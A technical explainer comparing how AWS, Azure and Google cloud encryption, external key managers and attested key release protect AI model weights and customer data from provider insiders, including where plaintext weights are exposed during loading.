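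In June 2025, amid European concern about dependence on American cloud companies, Microsoft promised the feature anyway. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* named Futurex, Thales and Utimaco as HSM manufacturers that would support it. A public preview followed in July 2026 in every public Azure region, but customers had to ask their Microsoft account team to turn it on.

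The service has since left preview. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reported its general availability on 21 October, the day after Microsoft announced it. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that customers can now hold the master key on hardware they own.

### How a request reaches the customer's HSM

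To use an external key, customers still need Azure Managed HSM, the dedicated service in which Microsoft's software keeps the HSM credentials inside processor enclaves. Azure holds only a reference to the external key, according to Fortanix. The customer provides a proxy that connects Managed HSM to the outside HSM. Microsoft publishes the specification, so customers can buy a proxy, pay a partner to run one or write their own.

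Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)* describes one such proxy. It accepts the same four kinds of request as a proxy for AWS. Suppose a developer's file F is in Azure Storage, encrypted under the data key D, and the root key R is in the developer's own HSM. Reading the file takes five steps:

1. Azure Storage sends the encrypted data key, E_R(D), to Managed HSM.
2. Managed HSM checks that the storage account has a role that allows it to use this key.
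3. Managed HSM connects to the proxy, and each side verifies the other's certificate.
4. The proxy has the developer's HSM decrypt E_R(D), and returns D.
5. Managed HSM passes D to Azure Storage, which decrypts F.

The third step is mutual TLS, which AWS stopped supporting for its external keys in June 2026. Microsoft issues and automatically renews the certificate for Managed HSM. The certificate identifies one Managed HSM, so the proxy can reject requests from any other Azure customer's HSM.

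The fourth step differs from the AWS and Google designs, in which the provider adds its own layer of encryption and the customer's key manager never has D in plaintext. In Azure's design, D appears to leave the customer's HSM in plaintext, protected only by the TLS connection. In its guidance on key management for sovereign clouds, Microsoft calls it vital that nobody compromises the connection while the unencrypted data key is being returned. A company that hosts the HSM for the customer could therefore capture D, and could read F if it also obtained the encrypted file.

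The service works only for data at rest, and it supports only some of the operations that Managed HSM performs with its own keys.

The proxy also has little information to judge a request by. The example in Eviden's instructions contains a request number, a second number for matching the log entry with Azure's, and the name of the Managed HSM. AWS, by contrast, names the user or service that made the call, and Google can add a reason. Microsoft acknowledges that a forwarded request may not identify the calling service and that the proxy can check only that it came from Azure's key service.

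A customer can recover some of this control by creating a separate external key for each purpose, because every request to encrypt or decrypt includes the key's name. An AI developer could use one key only for model weights and have the proxy refuse requests for that key outside planned deployments. During a deployment, the developer still wouldn't know which Azure service or employee initiated a request.

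In Eviden's setup, the customer grants the Managed HSM's identity permission to read the external key as well as to encrypt and decrypt with it. Microsoft's specification has no request for fetching a key, but Eviden's server also has a general-purpose interface and treats the Managed HSM as an ordinary user. Someone who stole the Managed HSM's certificate and private key might be able to download R through that interface. Customers should block Azure from reaching the interface, or at least confirm that R isn't exportable.

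### Whether an external key adds security

Microsoft says external keys are for "meeting specific regulatory constraints, not increasing baseline security". It recommends them only where a law or contract requires the key to be outside Azure, and says Managed HSM is otherwise the stronger choice. Microsoft adds no charge for external keys, so price is probably not the reason for this advice. The customer pays for the outside hardware and is responsible for any outage there.

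In its argument, Microsoft distinguishes between extracting a root key and misusing it. To extract a key from a Managed HSM backup, a thief would need the backup, the customer's security domain file and enough of the customer's RSA keys to decrypt that file. The customer can store these in different places. With an external HSM, the same team often controls both the backup and the key that decrypts it, and team members log in with credentials that a person can read and therefore steal.

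Misusing the key is easier than extracting it from the HSM. As with AWS, someone who stole the proxy's credentials could call the HSM directly and skip the proxy's checks. The customer can require several people to approve administrative changes, but can't require this for each decryption, because Azure's services must be able to use the key at all hours.

These are sound warnings about hackers and the customer's own staff, but whether an external key protects against an insider at Microsoft depends on that insider's position.

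An external key most clearly improves protection against key-service operators. With Managed HSM alone, R is in Microsoft's data centre, and staff who could sign and deploy altered enclave software could probably obtain the secrets that protect R. With an external key, R is never in that data centre. The altered software could still send the proxy requests to decrypt data keys, but the customer could log each request and disconnect the HSM. Similarly, someone with physical access who extracted secrets from the enclaves might be able to send requests for a time, but would not obtain a root key that they could use indefinitely.

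Storage and backup staff, service engineers, host administrators, and the technicians who work on the machines that process F lose very little access, for the same reasons as with AWS External Key Store.

An external key also leaves the developer dependent on Microsoft Entra ID, Azure's identity service. Managed HSM uses tokens signed by Entra ID to identify callers. If an insider could issue a false token for the developer's storage account, Managed HSM would forward the request over a genuine connection, and the proxy would have no basis for rejecting it.

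Microsoft's statement is too broad, because an external key reduces what a malicious key-service operator could take. Its advice is still reasonable for most customers, because a badly secured proxy is probably a more common problem than a Microsoft engineer with access to the enclave's signing key. Customers who choose an external HSM take on the proxy risk to reduce the insider risk.

Microsoft addresses the risk from service engineers by supervising their remote access. In June 2025, it announced Data Guardian, under which its own staff living in Europe would approve and watch remote access by engineers elsewhere. By October 2026, according to Stanciuc, the plan was for a European partner company to oversee engineers' remote logins to customers' production systems. A companion tool, Production Touch Ledger, records the access in a log that nobody can alter undetected. An outside company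 is a more independent observer than Microsoft's own staff, but the service is only for customers in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, and it covers remote logins, not technicians who are physically at the server.

### The two keys in Double Key Encryption

Microsoft 365, the company's office software and email service, has an option called Customer Key that lets the customer control the root keys. Microsoft says this encryption "isn't designed to block Microsoft personnel from accessing your data". Customers authorise Microsoft 365 to use the keys for features such as search and spam filtering, so its servers still decrypt the data.

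Double Key Encryption instead encrypts a document on the user's computer before it reaches Microsoft. HyTrust's *About Double Key Encryption (DKE)* explains that a symmetric key encrypts the document and two other keys protect the symmetric key. One of these two keys is in Azure, and the other is in a service that the customer runs.

Suppose an employee marks a Word document, F, as top secret, and the customer has set that label to use Double Key Encryption. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* gives the order of events. Word fetches the public half of Microsoft's key, which it keeps for 30 days by default, and then the public half of the customer's key. It encrypts the part of the file's metadata that controls access, first under the customer's key and then under Microsoft's. If D is the symmetric key, C the customer's key and M Microsoft's, the saved file contains

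E_D(F) and E_M(E_C(D))

When a reader opens the document, Microsoft's service checks the reader's permission and removes the outer layer, leaving E_C(D). The customer's service then makes its own check and removes the inner layer, leaving D. Word uses D to decrypt the document in the memory of the reader's computer.

Microsoft's servers never receive D, because Microsoft's encryption layer is the outer one and removing it leaves ciphertext. AWS External Key Store reverses the layers, so AWS ends up with the plaintext data key.

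Microsoft lets customers run their service on their own premises or in a cloud. If a customer runs it on a virtual machine in Azure, the private half of C will be in the memory of a machine that Microsoft operates, and a host administrator might be able to copy it.

The customer's service also uses Entra ID to identify the reader. A Microsoft insider who could issue a false token for an authorised employee might therefore get both services to remove their layers of encryption. The customer's service can't rely on a certificate from the employee's computer as a further check, because the Office desktop programs don't send one, according to Microsoft's *Double Key Encryption FAQ*. Customers can instead accept connections only from their own network, so that a false token isn't enough.

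### What stops working

Customers can store these documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file services, but can't open them there. They have to use supported desktop programs, which for Office means the Windows versions. Microsoft lists several other features that fail because its servers cannot read the content:

- Email rules that inspect attachments for malware or spam cannot examine an encrypted one, so a malicious file could pass through.
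- Search doesn't index the documents, and eDiscovery, the tool that lawyers use to find evidence, cannot read them.
- Colleagues cannot edit a document together in the browser.
- Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, cannot use a document even while an employee has it open on their own computer.

Third-party software can process the documents if it supports Double Key Encryption and the customer gives it the necessary permissions. Each program with these permissions is another place where the plaintext appears.

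An outdated copy of Office can also send Microsoft the text of a document that its servers cannot decrypt in storage. Some Office features send the text of an open document to Microsoft's servers for analysis. According to Microsoft, the latest versions block this for documents protected with Double Key Encryption, but older versions allow it unless the customer turns those features off.

Microsoft suggests using Double Key Encryption only for an organisation's most sensitive data, which makes up about 5 percent of the total in its example. An AI developer could use it for a memo about an unreleased training method. But Microsoft designed Double Key Encryption for documents and email, and protecting model weights requires a more general form of the same idea.

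### Client-side encryption for files in storage

With client-side encryption, the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them. If R is also kept in a key manager outside the provider, the provider has no key of its own and takes no part in decryption, so the developer doesn't have to trust the provider's identity service either.

While the file is in storage, no insider in any of the five positions can read its content. Key-service operators have no key to extract and no connection through which to request a decryption. The other four groups find only ciphertext, even in the storage server's memory, because the server never decrypts the file.

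Provider staff who can't read the file might still infer the model's size from the file's size, and they can see in the access log when the developer downloads the file and from which network. An insider can also delete the file, so the developer needs a copy somewhere else.

Replacing the file without detection is harder. Authenticated encryption attaches a check value that nobody can compute without the key, so the developer can detect any change to the ciphertext. It would not reveal that someone had restored an older version the developer had encrypted under the same key. To detect that, the developer can keep a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the current version.

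An insider could copy the ciphertext and wait for the developer to lose control of R. The developer's own staff and computers therefore become the main targets. The developer must also avoid losing R, because the provider cannot help recover the weights.

The inconvenience is small for an archived model, because the provider's services rarely need to search or analyse a weights file, and the developer has to download and decrypt it only when someone wants to use it. The provider's staff still have only ciphertext if the developer then runs the model on its own machines, but running it on rented accelerators requires decrypting the weights inside the provider's data centre.

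## Where the plaintext goes when a model's weights are loaded

Before a rented accelerator can run a model, the weights have to be copied from encrypted storage into the accelerator's memory and decrypted on the way. The provider's storage service decrypts them under server-side encryption, while under client-side encryption the developer's own program does so after the download. An external key can protect the stored files in both arrangements, but with server-side encryption, more of the provider's machines handle plaintext before the model starts.

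### When the storage service decrypts

Take a model whose weights are in Amazon S3, under a key in AWS External Key Store. The file F is one part of the weights and D is its data key. A program on a rented virtual machine loads F in six steps:

1. S3's disks contain F as ciphertext, beside its encrypted data key. Storage and backup staff can copy both but cannot read F.
2. The program requests F. S3 sends the encrypted data key to AWS KMS, the developer's key manager removes the outer layer of encryption, and AWS KMS removes the inner layer and returns D to S3. Someone who could read the memory of the S3 server, or probably of the AWS KMS host that passes D along, would now have the key to F.
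3. S3 decrypts F and, according to AWS, removes D from memory as soon as possible. F is now plaintext in the S3 server. An engineer who can alter or debug S3's software might be able to copy it, and so might an administrator of that server.
4. S3 sends F to the virtual machine over an encrypted TLS connection, which AWS requires for these files. Someone who taps the cable gets only ciphertext.
5. F arrives in host memory, the main memory of the server that runs the virtual machine. A technician with a probe might be able to read it there, and so might a host administrator if AWS's restrictions failed.
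6. The program copies F into accelerator memory, where the same people might reach it for as long as the model runs.

The developer's key manager is used only in the second step, so it cannot affect the later copies of F in the S3 server, the host and the accelerator.

### When the developer's program decrypts

AWS supplies a library, the S3 Encryption Client, that lets customers encrypt files before uploading them. S3 treats these files like any others and plays no role in encrypting or decrypting them. When a program downloads one, AWS explains, the library decrypts the data key with the customer's root key, decrypts the file, discards the data key and passes the plaintext to the program, all on the machine where the program runs.

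The table compares the two paths. For client-side encryption, it assumes the program calls the developer's external key manager directly rather than through AWS KMS.

| Place | Server-side encryption | Client-side encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted object on disk | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Data key | Plaintext in AWS KMS and S3 | Plaintext in the virtual machine |
| Storage service | Plaintext weights, briefly | Ciphertext |
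| Network | Plaintext weights inside a TLS connection | Ciphertext inside a TLS connection |
| Host memory | Plaintext weights | Plaintext weights |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext weights while the model runs | Plaintext weights while the model runs |

Client-side encryption protects data from S3's engineers, the administrators of S3's servers and anyone who breaks the TLS connection. It does not address the threats in the last two rows. AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption* says data encrypted this way "is never exposed to any third party, including AWS". That is a fair description of upload, storage and download. But if the encryption library runs on a virtual machine rented from AWS, the data's secrecy also depends on AWS's restrictions on its host administrators and technicians.

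Customers can also undo the protection by accident. According to AWS, two of its data-analysis services, Athena and Redshift, can read files customers encrypted with the library. A customer who lets them read those files puts the plaintext back inside a service that AWS operates. This is unlikely to matter for weights, which nobody needs to query, but it could matter for training data.

### A terabyte of weights on 20 servers

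Some numbers show how little of a model's working life involves the key manager. They rest on these assumptions, which are for illustration and do not describe a particular developer:

- The weights take up 1 terabyte, in 500 files of 2 gigabytes.
- Each file has its own 32-byte data key.
- The developer runs 20 replicas, or identical copies of the model, and each one loads every file.
- S3 does not keep any keys between requests.
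- Loading takes 10 minutes, and a replica then runs for 30 days.

The key manager receives

500 files × 20 replicas = 10,000 decryption requests

but the number of different data keys is only 500, and their total size is

500 × 32 bytes = 16,000 bytes

The first replica's load already releases all 500 keys. The other 9,500 requests release the same keys again, so refusing the twentieth replica protects nothing that AWS's systems have not already handled. The 500 keys total 16,000 bytes, about five pages of ordinary text. A company that watches its network for large transfers might notice a terabyte leaving, but would be unlikely to notice the keys. An insider who already had a copy of the ciphertext, perhaps from a backup, would need only the keys to decrypt it.

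The 10,000 requests average about 17 per second over 10 minutes, far below the 1,800 per second that AWS allows by default for an external key store. AWS logs the file name with each decryption, so the developer can check that each name appears exactly 20 times. A twenty-first entry means that a replica restarted or somebody else read the file. Turning on S3 Bucket Keys, which lets S3 reuse a key for a few minutes, might reduce the requests to about 100, but the log entries would then name only the bucket. With or without Bucket Keys, counting the entries would not reveal an insider who copied the weights from a server's memory during a legitimate load.

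Loading occupies this share of a replica's life:

10 minutes ÷ (10 minutes + 43,200 minutes) ≈ 0.02%

Disabling the external key has no effect on that replica for the remaining 99.98 percent of the time. During the 10 minutes, it can block access only to the files that S3 has not yet decrypted. If every replica restarted once a day, the share of time when disabling the key could have an effect would rise to about 0.7 percent.

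This percentage applies to a running model. An insider trying to decrypt the stored copy has to get past the key manager on any day, unless a service still has the data keys in memory.

The numbers of decryptions and keys are different when the weights are loaded from a virtual disk. With Amazon EBS, AWS says that the server hosting the virtual machine does the encryption and decryption, so the storage system holds only ciphertext and the network between them carries only ciphertext, as with client-side encryption. But AWS reuses a snapshot's data key for every disk that a customer creates from it under the same root key. A developer who made 20 disks from one snapshot would need about 20 decryptions, one for each disk attached, and a single 32-byte key would protect the whole terabyte. An insider who extracted that key from one of the 20 servers could decrypt the other 19 disks and the snapshot.

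### What a customer's key covers on hosted model services

Many companies don't load weights themselves but send prompts to a model that a cloud provider runs. Some also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data. The three largest providers let these customers use their own encryption keys, but mainly for files the customers created. The providers do not list the base weights, those of the original model offered to everyone, among the items that customers can encrypt with their own keys.

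| | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| The customer's own model files | Fine-tuned and imported models | Uploaded models and some fine-tuned ones | Fine-tuned OpenAI models |
| Stored prompts and related data | Session data | Some stored conversations | Uploaded files, project files and evaluation data |
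| Effect of withdrawing the key | Bedrock loses access to the model | Google's platform takes the model out of service | Models already deployed keep running |

Leaving out the base weights makes sense. Thousands of customers use the same base model, so no single customer's key could control it, and most of those customers have no right to the weights. A customer of a hosted service mostly has to worry about its prompts and whatever it added to the model.

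AWS's *Data encryption* lists fine-tuned models, agents, evaluation jobs and document collections among the things a customer's key can encrypt in Amazon Bedrock. Customers can also import their own weights, usually a modified open model. For these, AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes the customer's key as a second layer on top of a key that AWS owns.

Bedrock can still access the model despite the second layer. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that Bedrock creates a grant, a standing permission to have AWS KMS decrypt the model's data keys, and that the grant remains active for as long as the model is in use. An engineer who could make Bedrock load the model would therefore need no further approval from the customer. The customer can revoke the grant to stop Bedrock from accessing the encrypted model, but AWS does not explain what happens to a copy already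 in an accelerator. The same guide says that a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data, so someone who stole one might also recover some of the customer's documents.

For many models, Bedrock does not have to store prompts, but AWS's *Data retention* makes an exception for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. To use these models, a customer without an exemption must let AWS keep its prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. Anthropic requires the review but does not receive the text. AWS does not mention customer keys in connection with this data, and a customer's key could not keep out reviewers whom the customer must allow in.

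This seems to conflict with what AWS said in December 2025, before those models came out. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* introduced a new engine for running models on Bedrock and said that no operator could sign in to the engine's machines, that the engine ran only signed software, and that the services handling model weights also had to prove through attestation which software they were running. It added that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer could access prompts anywhere in the process. Both statements can be true if the reviewers work from copies stored outside the engine. In that case, the 2025 claim covers only the machines that run the model, not every copy of a prompt.

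Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an option that stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. It is due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them in place of the provider's human reviewers. The monitoring software still has to read the text, so here too the customer's key protects the stored data, but a program run by someone else works on the plaintext.

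*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.* Google Cloud's *CMEK* says that a customer's key covers all the model files behind a deployed model, but "this does not include any in-memory data". The key can be external. If it is unavailable, the platform rejects requests that need it, and access can take up to 10 minutes to return once the key is available again. Some fine-tuning jobs, such as those on Google's TPU accelerators, don't support customer keys.

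Google also stores some conversations so that users can resume them, for up to 24 hours with one interface and up to 7 days with another. By default, it encrypts these conversations with its own keys. Customers can use their own keys instead through an extra setting, but only in Google's US and EU multi-regions. For other companies' models and open models, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off unless the customer turns it on.

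According to Microsoft, a customer's key protects project files, uploaded files and evaluation data stored in Microsoft Foundry. When fine-tuning runs on what Microsoft calls serverless compute, Microsoft encrypts the machines' operating-system disks with a key it manages, so the customer's key does not cover everything involved in making the model. The base models run on Microsoft's own servers, with no connection to the companies that developed the models.

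Google and Microsoft differ most in what happens when the customer withdraws the key. Google automatically takes the model out of service. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, from about 2024, says that withdrawing the key blocks new fine-tuning and new deployments, but that fine-tuned models already in service keep answering requests until someone deletes the deployment. A Microsoft customer who needs to shut everything off quickly would have to withdraw the key and delete the deployment.

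Google's approach is safer for customers who forget the second step, but it relies on Google's software to remove the model. Disabling the key does not make the weights in memory unreadable.

### Regulators on data in the clear

European data protection regulators similarly distinguish storage from processing, although they worry about access by foreign governments rather than rogue employees. In July 2020, the EU's highest court ruled in Schrems II that organisations sending personal data to countries such as the United States might need extra safeguards. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, then set out in its *Recommendations 01/2020* which safeguards it considered effective. It adopted the final version in June 2021.

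In the first of the Board's use cases, an organisation stores a backup with a foreign provider that has no need to read it. The Board considers encryption effective here if the organisation encrypts the data before sending it, the encryption is strong enough to resist the foreign government's codebreakers, and the keys are held solely by the organisation or by someone it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. Client-side encryption with an external key can meet these conditions.

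The sixth use case concerns a cloud provider that needs the data in the clear to do its work, in a country whose authorities have excessive powers to demand it. The Board could not envisage any effective technical measure for this case. It added that encrypting the data both in transit and at rest is not enough if the provider has the keys.

The use case depends on the provider's need for plaintext, which an external key does not remove. A customer with an external key therefore has only a weak argument in saying that its provider does not have the keys. The Board left room for later technology that would let a provider do the work without access to the plaintext.

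In November 2025, privatim, the conference of Swiss data protection officers, took a similar view. It said public authorities could use online software from large international providers for particularly sensitive personal data, or data they are legally required to keep confidential, only if the authority encrypts the data itself and the provider has no access to the key. For such data, that rules out most online software that has to read what its users write.

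Both bodies' technical reasoning also applies to model weights, although neither was writing about them and weights are often trade secrets rather than personal data. An archived model that the developer encrypted before uploading resembles the Board's backup example, while a model loaded on rented accelerators resembles its example of a cloud provider that needs unencrypted data.

### Ways to avoid exposed plaintext

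The simplest way to keep plaintext weights away from a provider's staff is to run the model on machines the developer owns and use the cloud only for encrypted storage. Many developers rent accelerators because they cannot do this at the scale they need. Confidential computing is an alternative that decrypts the weights on the host but hides them from the host's administrators.

Homomorphic encryption goes further, because the server computes on ciphertext and never decrypts anything. A toy version fits in a few lines. The secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the customer adds a random multiple of 10 and then a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the customer divides by 1,001, takes the remainder and reads its last digit. The digits 3 and 2 might become

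3 + 10 + 5 × 1,001 = 5,018

2 + 20 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,029

A server that does not know the key can add these ciphertexts and get 12,047. The customer divides by 1,001, finds a remainder of 35 and reads the last digit, 5, which is 3 + 2. The server can also multiply them and get 35,271,522. The remainder is now 286, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

The toy example also shows why the method is slow. The remainders of the two original ciphertexts were 13 and 22, and multiplying them gave 286. If the server multiplies by the second ciphertext again, the remainder should be 6,292, which ends in the correct digit, 2. But a remainder cannot exceed the key, so the customer gets 286 again and reads 6. Real schemes use far larger numbers and a different construction, but the same kind of growth limits them. They have to refresh the ciphertext from time to time through a computationally heavy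 operation called bootstrapping, and a language model needs billions of multiplications to produce each token, or word fragment.

Researchers have made it much faster to run language models on encrypted text. *THOR* (2024) took 10 minutes on one graphics processor to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. *Cachemir* (2026) took just under 100 seconds per output token with Llama-3-8B, which is about 70 times as large. At that speed, a 300-token answer would still take about eight hours, while the same model running on plaintext would finish in seconds.

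These systems encrypt the user's text and leave the weights in plaintext on the server, so they would protect a company's prompts from the provider but not a developer's model. Hiding the weights means encrypting them too, and multiplying two ciphertexts generally takes longer than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. The answers would also be encrypted under the developer's key, so the developer would have to decrypt each one before a user could read it.

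## Keys released only to attested hardware

Confidential computing lets a rented machine decrypt a model's weights at full speed while the processor prevents the machine's administrators from accessing them. It also lets a key manager require a hardware report of which software is running before it uses or hands over a key. With this check, called attested key release, the customer can refuse requests from the wrong program. How far this restrains the provider depends on who signs the hardware's report and who checks it, and in some commercial versions the provider does both.

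### What the host administrator can no longer read

In a confidential virtual machine, a processor feature such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP encrypts the machine's memory with keys generated inside the chip. Programs run as usual because the processor decrypts data as it reads it. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, data is always encrypted outside the processor, so an administrator who dumps the host's memory learns nothing useful. The administrator can still stop the machine and see how much traffic it sends.

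Model weights in use spend most of their time in an accelerator, which needs its own protection. NVIDIA's recent data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) have a confidential mode for this. When the GPU starts, a controller on it agrees on a secret with the driver inside the confidential virtual machine. The driver then encrypts the weights before copying them through memory that the host can see. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of this mode on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, describes an engine on the GPU that decrypts incoming data and stores it in a protected region of GPU memory. A reset wipes this memory and deletes the session keys before the rest of the system can see the memory again. Hopper's confidential mode therefore uses encryption to protect the weights in transit, but seems to protect them in GPU memory by blocking access.

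### How a machine reports its software

As the machine starts, it takes a measurement, or cryptographic hash, of each piece of software before running it. It combines the measurements in a register that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, each step is

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Changing one byte of the kernel changes the final value, and later software cannot restore the expected one. A single value can cover a lot of software. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a register that records the kernel's start-up instructions, which contain a hash of the entire read-only file system. The register's value therefore matches the expected one only if every file in that system is unchanged.

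Attestation is a signed statement of these measurements. With TDX and SEV-SNP, the signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip, and anyone can verify the signature through the manufacturer's certificates. The statement also covers settings such as whether the host may debug the machine, which would let the host read the machine's memory. A confidential GPU produces a separate report on its firmware and mode.

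### The release, step by step

Suppose an AI developer encrypted a weights file, F, under a data key, D, before uploading it. The root key, R, is in the developer's own key manager. A confidential virtual machine with a GPU now needs the weights:

1. The key manager sends the machine a nonce, N, a random number it has never used before.
2. The program in the machine generates a key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. It asks the hardware to sign a report containing the measurements, M, the nonce and the public key, P.
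3. The key manager checks the signature, confirms that N is its own nonce, and compares M with the developer's list of approved values. It checks the GPU's report too.
4. If everything matches, the key manager decrypts E_R(D) and returns E_P(D), the data key encrypted to the machine's public key.
5. The program recovers D, decrypts F in protected memory and sends the weights to the GPU over the encrypted link.

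A host administrator can relay every message in this exchange and still not learn D. The nonce stops the administrator from replaying an old report from a machine that has since changed. Including P in the signed report stops the administrator from forwarding a genuine report with their own public key in place of P.

The protocol protects the weights only if the storage service has no permission to use R. Otherwise, an engineer could have that service decrypt F on an ordinary server without producing an attestation report, so attested release should be combined with client-side encryption.

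### AWS KMS and the Nitro System

AWS offers attested release for two kinds of environment. Nitro Enclaves are isolated compartments that a customer creates within a rented machine, partly to protect data from the customer's own users and applications. NitroTPM extends attestation to whole virtual machines. It is a virtual version of a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that records measurements. AWS (2025) announced in September 2025 that attestation for whole machines was generally available, including on machines with GPUs and AWS's own AI chips.

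The customer writes the approved measurements into the key's policy. An example policy from AWS allows only machines with a particular role and particular values in two measurement registers to use a key. According to AWS, when a program sends a decryption request with its attestation document, AWS KMS compares the document with the policy and encrypts its answer under the public key in the document. A host that intercepts the answer therefore gets only ciphertext.

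Such a policy can easily leave a way around the attestation requirement. AWS KMS's default policy gives the customer's account full access to the key, including ordinary decryption. Adding a second rule that requires attestation doesn't cancel the first, so a thief with the account's credentials could send a request without an attestation document. AWS suggests rewriting the broad rule so that it no longer covers decryption, but an administrator who can edit the policy could still restore that permission.

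AWS's Nitro System signs the attestation document, and AWS KMS checks it. This protects well against the customer's staff, stolen credentials and a tampered machine image. It protects against AWS itself only if AWS's hardware, hypervisor and key service work as described. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs of the Nitro Isolation Engine, its formally verified isolation software. Their inspection would provide valuable evidence about the design, but customers would still depend on AWS's signature to know which version was running.

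An external key doesn't remove this dependence. The fields that AWS sends to an external key store's proxy don't include the attestation document, so the proxy would have to rely on AWS KMS's check.

### Azure Secure Key Release

Azure's version releases the root key itself. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the feature is available in the premium tier of Azure Key Vault and in Managed HSM, the dedicated service. The customer must mark the key as exportable when creating it and attach a release policy. Microsoft's template offers RSA and elliptic-curve keys. With RSA, the developer can encrypt D under the public half and have Azure release the private half to the attested machine.

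The machine first sends its evidence to Microsoft Azure Attestation, which checks it and issues a signed token listing claims such as the hardware type and the measurements. Key Vault compares the claims with the policy and, according to Microsoft, encrypts the released key to a temporary key belonging to the machine's virtual TPM.

Releasing R gives the customer less control than AWS's method does. An attested machine on AWS requests each data key separately, so the customer can cut it off between files. An Azure machine that has received R can decrypt every data key under R without another request. A developer can limit what each released key can decrypt by using a separate exportable key for each model.

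Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whose attestation tokens Key Vault accepts. *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, in a 2024 copy, allows tokens from other attestation services if they have the expected structure and a certificate from DigiCert. *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*, in a 2026 copy, limits releases to claims from Microsoft's own service. A customer who wants an outside verifier should test whether Key Vault accepts its tokens before designing around it.

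Microsoft also supplies part of the evidence on which the token is based. On Azure's AMD machines, according to Cohere, AMD's launch measurement covers the paravisor, the Microsoft firmware that runs the virtual TPM inside the confidential machine. The virtual TPM then attests to the kernel and everything above it. A policy that requires a specific paravisor measurement would detect a substituted paravisor, but the customer still has to trust the approved version.

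### Google's external managers and confidential machines

Google's Ubiquitous Data Encryption comes closest to the five-step protocol, because the root key stays in an external key manager that can require attestation. With ordinary Google external keys, a storage service receives the data key in plaintext. According to Thales' *Google External Key Manager Ubiquitous Data Encryption Resources*, Ubiquitous Data Encryption keeps the data key encrypted end to end between the workload and the key manager, while Google's key service relays their messages.

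The customer can set separate conditions for encrypting and decrypting data keys, and Thales lists four combinations. In the one most useful to an AI developer, the developer encrypts the weights on its own premises and uploads them, and only an attested confidential machine can decrypt the data key. In the reverse arrangement, only a confidential machine can encrypt, so a recipient using an ordinary computer elsewhere knows the data came from a confidential machine. The customer can also require attestation for both operations or for neither.

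Thales labeled the feature a technical preview in an older release of its documentation and told customers not to use it in production. It still offers the feature in the newer *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources*.

Google has also announced a Confidential External Key Manager. Google Cloud's *Cryptographic proof*, a conference session listing, promises customers "possession and control" of their keys in a fast, verifiable, confidential environment. This suggests that the key manager itself runs on confidential hardware, possibly near Google's services to reduce delays. The listing gives no release date and does not identify who would operate the manager or sign its attestations. Depending on who fills those roles, Google's staff might still be able to reach the keys by unusual means.

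Confidential Space, another Google product, is already in general use and runs an approved program on data from several parties without showing the data to the program's operator. Google Cloud Attestation normally checks the evidence and signs the resulting claims. Google announced in June 2026 that Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, was generally available as an alternative for Confidential Space (Lugani and Narjala, *Verifiable, private AI*, 2026). Intel's service can check the environment before a key manager releases any keys.

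### When the provider can approve itself

A provider insider can defeat attested release by forging the attestation evidence, by falsifying the result of its verification, or by making the key service ignore that result. Attested release therefore withholds the key from the provider only if parties other than the provider produce the evidence, verify it, and run the key service.

| Arrangement | Who signs the evidence | Who checks it and controls the key | Can the provider approve itself? |
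|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro | AWS | AWS | Yes |
| Azure Secure Key Release on AMD machines | AMD, then Microsoft's virtual TPM | Microsoft | Yes, with a false token or by skipping the check |
| Google machine with AMD SEV and an external key manager | Google's virtual TPM | The customer's manager | Yes, with false evidence |
| Google machine with Intel TDX, Google's verifier and an external key manager | Intel's hardware | Google checks, the customer's manager releases | Yes, with a false token |
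| Google machine with Intel TDX, Intel's verifier and Google's key service | Intel's hardware | Intel checks, Google releases | Yes, by ignoring the token |
| Google machine with Intel TDX, Intel's verifier and an external key manager | Intel's hardware | Intel checks, the customer's manager releases | Not through its software alone |

The third row depends on how Google attests machines that use AMD SEV, an older feature than SEV-SNP. *Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025) describes this attestation as based on a virtual TPM. AMD's hardware encrypts the memory, but the evidence about what runs in it comes through Google's virtual TPM.

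The table shows where the customer still relies on the provider's internal controls. Even where the answer is "yes", an insider would need control over a signing key, the verifier's software or the key service, and all three providers guard those closely.

Moving the key to another cloud does not necessarily help. Kolga and Lo explain that a Confidential Space program can present Google's attestation token to AWS and use keys stored there. AWS would then enforce the policy, but it would rely on Google's signature and so would still accept a false token. Using Intel's verifier removes that problem. Intel also offers what it calls Faithful Verification, a proof that each part of its verification service ran unmodified code in its own enclaves, which reduces the risk from a dishonest Intel employee.

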